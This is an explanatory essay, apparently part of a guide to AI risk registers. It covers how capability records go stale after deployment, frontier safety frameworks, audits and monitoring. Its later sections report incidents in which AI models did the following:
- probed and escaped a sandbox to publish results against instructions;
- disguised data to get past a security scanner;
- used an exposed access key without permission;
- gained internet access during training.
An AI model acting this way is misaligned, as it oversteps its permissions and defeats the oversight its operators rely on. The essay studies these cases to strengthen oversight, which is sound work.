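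The near-zero scores for finding unknown risks are the most relevant to envelope fit. They suggest that the frameworks mostly committed developers to check abilities already on a list. But Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks promised, so a company that searches widely without promising to do so would also score zero. They also scored whether a process was present, not how good it was. The scoring takes judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the third-placed framework, from the Emirati company G42.

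Several of the documents have changed since the assessment. Stelling and colleagues note that they scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025 and that the company released a new version in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new version dropped the company's pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. The assessment had given Anthropic 50% for its commitments to pause, one of the four highest scores on that criterion. Google has issued a 2026 edition of its framework, and Meta has replaced its assessed framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The scores for at least these three companies therefore apply to superseded versions, and someone writing a register today should read the current ones.

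### Who checks the rows

The owner of a row shouldn't be the only person who judges whether it is right. Bank supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for criticism by people who know enough to find mistakes, are independent enough to point them out, and have enough standing in the organisation to get something changed. At the software company, an outside consultant may have the knowledge and independence but not the standing. An engineer on the agent's own team may have the knowledge but lack both independence and standing.

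The most useful way to challenge the fit row is to try to exceed the stated limit. Someone who didn't help build the scaffold could spend a week improving it and then rerun 20 long jobs. If she gets seven successes where the engineers got three, the difference is too small to prove much by itself, but her transcripts may show a technique the engineers missed.

Under the Federal Reserve guidance, internal auditors examine whether the organisation's practices are rigorous and whether it follows them, but they generally don't repeat the validation. An auditor would check that the 13 November retest took place, that the permission settings match the interim restriction, and that somebody acted when an indicator reached its preset value.

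Developers have started to accept outside audits, but these mostly cover procedure. In the assessment of the twelve frameworks, G42 scored 90% on external audit for committing to a yearly check of its compliance. Anthropic scored 75% for roughly annual reviews, which it limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". All twelve companies scored 0% on committing to let outside evaluators report without interference.

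Illinois's AI safety law, enacted on 6 July 2026, will require frontier model developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year to hire an independent third party to audit them every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law also sets rules for auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York have similar laws but don't require independent audits.

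The law requires an audit of whether the developer meets the Act's requirements for its safety framework, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes. A developer could follow its framework exactly and still record a wrong limit because it tested the model with a poor scaffold. Whether an auditor would object depends largely on the framework's requirements for elicitation. The auditor has something specific to check if the framework commits the developer to testing at the largest budget that users can buy, but very little if it only commits the developer to "appropriate" tests.

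Other parts of the law may help more with fit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that developers must publish and justify any material change to their framework within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues had complained that some commitments grew weaker without explanation. Developers must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments before or when they release a new frontier model, and say to what extent outside evaluators took part.

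These duties don't apply to the software company, which only builds on someone else's model. It has to arrange its own challenge, and the cheapest way is probably to have another engineer spend a week on it each quarter.

### Whether the register becomes paperwork

Many people who have worked with risk registers are sceptical of them, with some reason. Reviewers can mark a row "reviewed, no change" every quarter for years. Managers may treat a complete register as proof that they have dealt with the risks in it, and an organisation can spend more time wording a risk than testing for it. Language models make this worse because they can fill in every box with fluent prose within minutes.

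Barrett and colleagues describe a version of the problem in safety cases, which they call pathological coherence. A document can be very coherent because its writers left out the awkward facts. One member of the trial team grew wary of a safety argument precisely because it seemed to have no gaps. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking whether the writers acknowledge a doubt in one place and neutralise it elsewhere, and whether the argument works only because someone drew the system's boundary narrowly. The software company's original entry would have failed the second question, because "fewer than 5%" looked reasonable only as long as nobody asked about budgets above 2 million tokens.

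The best protection is to tie the row to something that stops working if nobody maintains it. The software company could set permission for overnight runs to expire on 13 November. If the retest hasn't happened by then, the agent stops running at night, and the head of engineering, who wants those runs, has a reason to get the test done. The nightly token cap could also take its value from the register, so nobody can raise it without changing the row. An expiry date can still fail if managers extend it every time, but there would then be a record of who extended it and why.

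The company should also keep the register short, because five fit rows may get an owner's attention but two hundred will almost certainly turn into paperwork. It needs fit rows only for the limits that a safeguard relies on and for the most important unknowns, not for every task the agent might perform.

A manager can test whether this has already happened. She can ask which decisions the register changed in the past year. She can also put a wrong date or an impossible figure in one row, tell one colleague, and see how long the owner takes to notice. If the register changed no decisions and nobody notices the error, the company would do better to drop most of the register and spend the time on the retest.

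There is little direct evidence on whether risk registers help with AI. The assessment of the twelve frameworks covered only what they promise, and the residual-incomprehension trial took place in a fictional company. The main reasons to keep the fit row are that it takes a few hours a month and that, without it, the software company has no set place to record that three finished jobs undermined its reason for letting the agent run unsupervised at night.

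## How to keep the record true once the model is in use

Suppose the software company's retest on 13 November produces an accurate entry for its coding agent. Over the next few weeks, one engineer connects the agent to the web, another runs four copies of it on the same job, and the developer replaces the model with a newer version. The company has done no training, but its entry now describes an agent it no longer runs.

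### What can change while the weights stay the same

New tools are the most obvious reason a model's capabilities change once it is in use. An agent that fails a job because it doesn't know a software library may finish it once it can look up the documentation. New permissions can matter as much. If an agent that could only read the company's bug tracker can now write to it, it can leave notes there for its next session, which gives it a memory that nobody tested.

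Engineers may also let the agent run longer or use more tokens, which can raise its success rate but also change how well it follows instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. An agent told not to change the billing code might therefore comply in every one-hour test but change it in the eighth hour of a real job.

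A better scaffold can have a larger effect than either, and it can come into use without anyone deciding to adopt it, for example when an open-source component updates automatically.

Several agents working together can do more than one agent can. If a single agent finishes a long job 5% of the time, and four copies try it independently, at least one will finish about 19% of the time. The copies can also divide up the work or pass information to each other. In April 2026, OpenAI gave a group of agents a workbook to complete using only local files. They had trouble sharing the files, so one agent uploaded them to the public internet and sent the others a link, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. This problem would not have come up in a test of a single agent.

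Fine-tuning changes only the customer's copy of the weights, so the developer's record still describes the original model. The experiments on elicitation showed that a few good examples can bring out an ability.

The developer may also update the model without telling anyone. Some developers offer a model both as a dated snapshot and under a general name that always points to the latest version. The company's entry names the snapshot of 3 August, but if its settings file uses the general name, the agent could change on any day. Even with a fixed snapshot, the developer can alter the filters or hidden instructions around it.

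The company can look for such changes by giving the agent the same 100 short jobs every week, chosen so that it solves about half. If the company compares two weekly runs at the 5% significance level, it would detect a change of 20 percentage points in the success rate about four times in five, but would usually miss a change of 10 points.

An entry can also turn out to be wrong even though the agent hasn't changed. If another laboratory publishes a scaffold that doubles the same model's success rate, the company's stated limit was probably too low all along.

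### Who can see each change

Neither the developer nor the company that deploys the model can see all of this alone.

| Change | Who can see it | What they should tell the other |
|---|---|---|
| New version, filters or hidden instructions | Developer | The date and nature of the change, in advance, with time to compare the old and new versions |
| Developer withdraws a limit or raises its risk classification | Developer | Which tasks and conditions it affects |
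| New tools, scaffold or number of agents | Deployer | Nothing routinely, but any ability that contradicts the developer's record |
| More computation | Both see the tokens, but only the deployer knows what they were for | The largest budget each has tested |
| Fine-tuning | Both, if the developer provides the service; only the customer, if it has the weights | The kind of task trained on, and any new ability |
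| Unexplained success in use | Usually the deployer | The task, setup and transcript, without clients' data |

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers part of this exchange. A signatory has to keep a description of how its model is built into AI systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware". A signatory that offers such systems itself has to monitor the model inside them. Signatories must also tell customers and other outsiders about any direct channel they have for reporting serious incidents. An agent finishing an unexpectedly long job is not a serious incident, so the software company can't rely on the Code to get that information to the developer.

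The company should put its exchange with the developer in the contract. It could ask for 30 days' notice of a new version and access to the old snapshot during that time. In return, it could promise to report any success that contradicts the developer's published limits. Developers may refuse special terms to a small customer, but the company can still use a dated snapshot and run the weekly jobs.

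### What the Code requires after release

A trigger point is a preset event or amount of change that requires a new test. Signatories to the safety chapter must describe and justify their trigger points. The Code suggests defining them by time, training compute, development stage, user access, inference compute (the computation a model uses when it answers or acts) or affordances (including the model's tools and permissions). It gives no numbers for these, so one signatory could test after every doubling of training compute and another after every tenfold increase, as long as each could justify its choice.

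At a trigger point, the signatory runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, which can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standard for elicitation. This makes frequent testing practical, but a low score is then weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. Depending on the results, the signatory may have to broaden its assessment or repeat it in full.

The signatory must carry out a full assessment before the model goes on the market, and again whenever it must update its Model Report. In this report, it must explain to the European AI Office why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The software company similarly decided in advance how many successes would make it withdraw an entry.

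The signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. For example, one of the stated conditions may have come true, or this model or a similar one may have been involved in a serious incident or near miss. The Code also lists material changes in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances, including through further training, extra tools or more inference compute, and changes in how people use the model or build it into other systems. Better evaluation methods and other signs that the original assessment was materially inaccurate also count, even if the model and its use haven't changed.

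If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the update before it puts the changed model on the market. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time". For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to an accepted reference model.

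OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes its public summary of how it meets these rules. Under the framework, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests at trigger points, which may include the release of an updated model or reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. A larger token budget or a new tool would count as a trigger point only if someone at OpenAI already suspected that it mattered. The software company's second test undermined a safeguard that nobody had doubted, which shows why this arrangement is weak.

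The exception to the six-month update is also wider in OpenAI's version. It applies if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed", whereas the Code also requires the model's propensities and affordances to be unchanged. A model that kept the same abilities but gained much broader internet access would qualify for the exception under OpenAI's summary but not under the Code. OpenAI may apply stricter rules internally, and the framework commits it to treating a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

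OpenAI has since proposed a stricter trigger at the development stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal it is still working towards.

### Triggers for the coding agent

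The software company doesn't train models, but it can adapt the Code's categories, starting with the 90-day limit already in its register.

| Category | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 90 days since the last full test | Full test within two weeks |
| Training compute and development stage | The developer offers a new version, or someone fine-tunes the current one | Full test before it runs overnight |
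| User access | People outside the engineering team can give the agent jobs | Quick test on the kinds of job they bring |
| Inference compute | The tokens for one job, added up across copies and sessions, would exceed the highest total tested | Keep the old cap or run a full test at the new one |
| Affordances | A new tool, permission or scaffold component, or a second agent on the same job | Quick test before the change takes effect |
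| Outside evidence | Someone publishes a much better result with the same model | Quick test using the published method |

A full test repeats the elicitation work and uses 40 long jobs. A quick test might use 20 jobs and the current prompt. Suppose the November retest puts the agent's success rate at 15%, and the company runs a full test whenever the agent succeeds at six or more jobs in a quick test. If the rate is still 15%, about 7% of quick tests will trigger an unnecessary full test. If the rate has doubled to 30%, only about 58% of quick tests will trigger a full one. Quick tests are useful for catching large changes, but they can't replace the full test due every 90 days.

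Small changes to a setup add up, as do small differences between successive models, so the company should compare each new setup with the last one it tested in full rather than with the previous setup.

### Monitoring for abilities missing from the record

Triggers work only for changes that somebody notices. To find the rest, the company has to look at what the agent actually does.

The simplest method is an alert for successes above a stated limit, such as the company register's count of finished long jobs. An engineer should estimate the length of each job before the agent starts, because people easily convince themselves afterwards that a finished job was small. The alert needs little more than the estimate, the token count and the test result, so nobody has to read private messages. However, it can't detect an ability that has no entry in the register, and a user can avoid it by splitting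 a long job into short ones.

Sampled review can find abilities that have no entry, because a reviewer reads whole sessions without looking for a particular task. It works badly for rare abilities. If an ability appears in 1 in 10,000 sessions, a reviewer who reads 1,000 random sessions has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. She would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. The company can improve the odds by sampling more of the longest sessions and of those with unusual combinations of tools. Even then, the reviewer sees only what people asked for.

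A model can read far more sessions than a person can. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had reasoning models review past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow this. The models looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then considered whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. The models then grouped the problems without a list of failures to look for.

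Some of these problems involved abilities the model lacked. In one conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and gave delivery times, so the user waited for hours. But a falling mood is probably a poor sign of an unrecorded ability, since users are usually pleased when the model can do more than they expected. A reviewer checking an operating envelope might do better to search for surprise, or for tasks the user didn't expect the model to finish, though Sheahan didn't test this approach.

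More capable models were better reviewers. In an offline test against labels from human experts, GPT-5 found real problems with fewer false alarms than OpenAI's o3, which did better than o1. A company that uses a cheaper, less capable model for such a review should therefore check its results against a sample that people have labelled.

These reviews reduce privacy. OpenAI also monitors the coding agents its own staff use, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor covers the whole conversation, including the model's reasoning and tool output. People see only the interactions it flags. Less than 0.1% of the traffic is outside its coverage, but this is mainly in custom or local setups, and an untested scaffold is more likely to be in a custom setup than in a standard one. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended real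 use.

The law firm has a harder problem, because its sessions contain clients' confidential documents. It could review them with a model on its own computers, limit who can open flagged sessions, and delete the logs after a fixed period. Or it could keep only metadata, such as which tools the model used and for how long. The metadata would show a new combination of tools, but not whether the model had found a security flaw in a document system.

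Reports from users and researchers cost the organisation little and can come from people with expertise it lacks. The Code lists user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties as examples of monitoring. It also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safety measures, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an accepted one. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. But people outside the organisation mostly report what is surprising, visible or annoying, and someone who discovers a useful method of attack has a strong reason to keep it secret.

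Staged release limits how much harm an ability can do before anyone finds it. The developer gives a small group access, watches what happens and then expands access. But early users may differ from later ones. For example, a hundred employees who want the model to work will use it differently from a criminal trying to get around its safeguards. Rare abilities may also not appear at all when only a small group is using the model.

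### Photo geolocation with o3

OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025. Within days, ChatGPT users were posting examples of the model using small details in a photograph to work out where the photograph was taken. Someone could use this to find out where a stranger lives or works.

The general ability to locate photos was already on record. OpenAI had tested an earlier model, GPT-4V, on broad geolocation, such as naming the city in a photo, and mentioned this in that model's system card in September 2023. But o3 could also crop and enlarge parts of a photo while it reasoned, and search the web for matching places, so GPT-4V's results were a poor guide to how precisely o3 could locate a photo with those tools. The developer should have a separate entry for the new model and its tools, with a measured distance error, even if the task already appears in an older card.

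### The model that OpenAI paused

In its post of 20 July 2026, OpenAI described what happened when it gave a limited number of staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing geometry problem. OpenAI had announced that result about two months before the post.

OpenAI's tests before giving staff access to the model did not capture the behaviour that followed. The post doesn't list those tests, but it explains that evaluations designed for models that work for shorter periods can miss what a more persistent model does, and that a useful evaluation should match the length of real runs.

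One failure occurred while OpenAI was internally evaluating a model on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. OpenAI had told the model it was evaluating to post its results only to the company's internal Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to submit results to a public code repository. Its sandbox was supposed to block this, but the model spent about an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published the result.

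OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cited its method, including one from another company's model. Pausing a model stops further actions but can't retrieve information it has already published.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been asked to solve. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it disguised what it was sending and tried again. It wrote, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a safeguard that checks one action at a time could miss the purpose of the sequence.

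OpenAI paused internal access and built new adversarial tests from the failures it had observed. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and reports that this kept the model behaving as intended for longer. It added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it until the user has looked at what the model is doing, and gave users better ways to inspect long sessions.

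OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning the model in recreations of a small set of internal situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention by the time of the post, several weeks later.

This is reasonable evidence that the safeguards work better on failures OpenAI already knew about, but much weaker evidence about new ones. OpenAI doesn't report the number of situations, the share of actions caught, or whether it replayed situations it had also used to design the safeguards. The model doesn't always repeat the same action in a replay, so some of the improvement could be chance. The severity ratings are also disputable. One "low-severity" case was a command that would have stopped every process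 the model was allowed to stop on that machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

### Ability and persistence in the OpenAI case

The model found a weakness in its sandbox within an hour. Its record should state that it can do this, at least in that sandbox, with those tools and that much time. Looking for a weakness instead of reporting the obstacle is a matter of propensity. Persistence involves both capability and propensity, because a model must be able to work coherently for hours and also tend to keep going when something blocks it.

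The comparison with earlier models is less clear. OpenAI reports that they were less persistent, found no weakness and gave up on the public submission. But they hardly tried, so their failure is poor evidence that they couldn't find a weakness. OpenAI reports no test of whether they could. It could put an earlier model in an isolated copy of the sandbox, tell it to search for weaknesses and give it several attempts of an hour each. If the earlier model found a weakness, the two models would differ mainly in propensity.

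Other organisations may have the same gap in their records. If someone wrote "cannot get out of its sandbox" because an older model always stopped and asked for help, they should reopen the entry. A new scaffold that tells the model to keep trying might be enough to make the entry false.

The repairs mostly affected propensity and control. Training the model to remember its instructions should make it break them less often, and the monitor can interrupt it when it does. Neither removes its ability to find weaknesses in a sandbox, so the record should still have listed that ability when OpenAI restored access.

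In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Thezvi credits OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing a candid account, but argues that the behaviour was predictable. Thezvi sees monitoring as a useful layer of defence, but argues that developers who keep fixing individual failures without fixing the underlying tendency will eventually miss one. OpenAI could reply that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so it has to learn partly from limited use. That justifies starting with limited access, but doesn't answer the objection about the underlying tendency.

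The software company should make at least some tests as long as a real night's work. It should include obstacles in the tests, such as a missing permission, and check whether the agent stops or looks for a way around them.

### OpenAI's reports on misalignment

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published six reports and *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which announced a procedure for disclosing unexpected or concerning model behaviour. Any employee can flag a case. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish cases within six business days if they need little further work and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases have no fixed deadline.

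The announcement followed criticism of how OpenAI had handled an earlier case. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. They pieced together deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents were responsible and that company officials had known about the episode and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI said it hadn't considered the activity a security incident.

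The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents wouldn't clearly have applied either. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harms within 15. A wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit any of these categories cleanly, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* makes this point about the security and harm categories. A newly discovered ability that hasn't yet harmed anyone fits them even less. Signatories would have to report such an ability to the AI Office only if it undermined the justification in the Model Report.

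The new deadlines should speed up disclosure if OpenAI meets them. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports when OpenAI discovered several of the six cases. The most recent was discovered on 9 August, 38 days before publication. Others were discovered on 9 July (69 days before) and 25 May (114 days before). Until publication, customers with similar agents could not use the findings to check their own records.

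In one of the cases from May, a model answering a routine question about a county's earnings found an exposed access key and used it without permission. A company that had never tested its agent for this behavior could list it as an unknown in its register and search its own code for exposed keys. It couldn't estimate how likely its agent is to do the same, because OpenAI warns that the reports don't show how often misalignment occurs. The absence of a report also isn't evidence that a model lacks an ability, because OpenAI's senior safety and alignment staff decide which flagged cases to pursue.

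### Outside assessors and other changes since October

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements for four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can see saved versions of models, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible, depending on the assessment. OpenAI expects this access to help the assessors find failures it hasn't anticipated.

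According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Among other claims, Apollo will examine the claim that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

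Two days later, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, OpenAI had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after an incident on 20 September, in which a model in training used a flaw in the network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each project to provide its own switch.

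According to the same report, risk rises when a model moves from training to internal use, because staff can then connect it to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal systems. In the Code's terms, both user access and affordances change, often within a day. A developer that tests only before public release would miss this change, as would a customer that tests its agent in a closed environment and then connects it to everything its engineers use.
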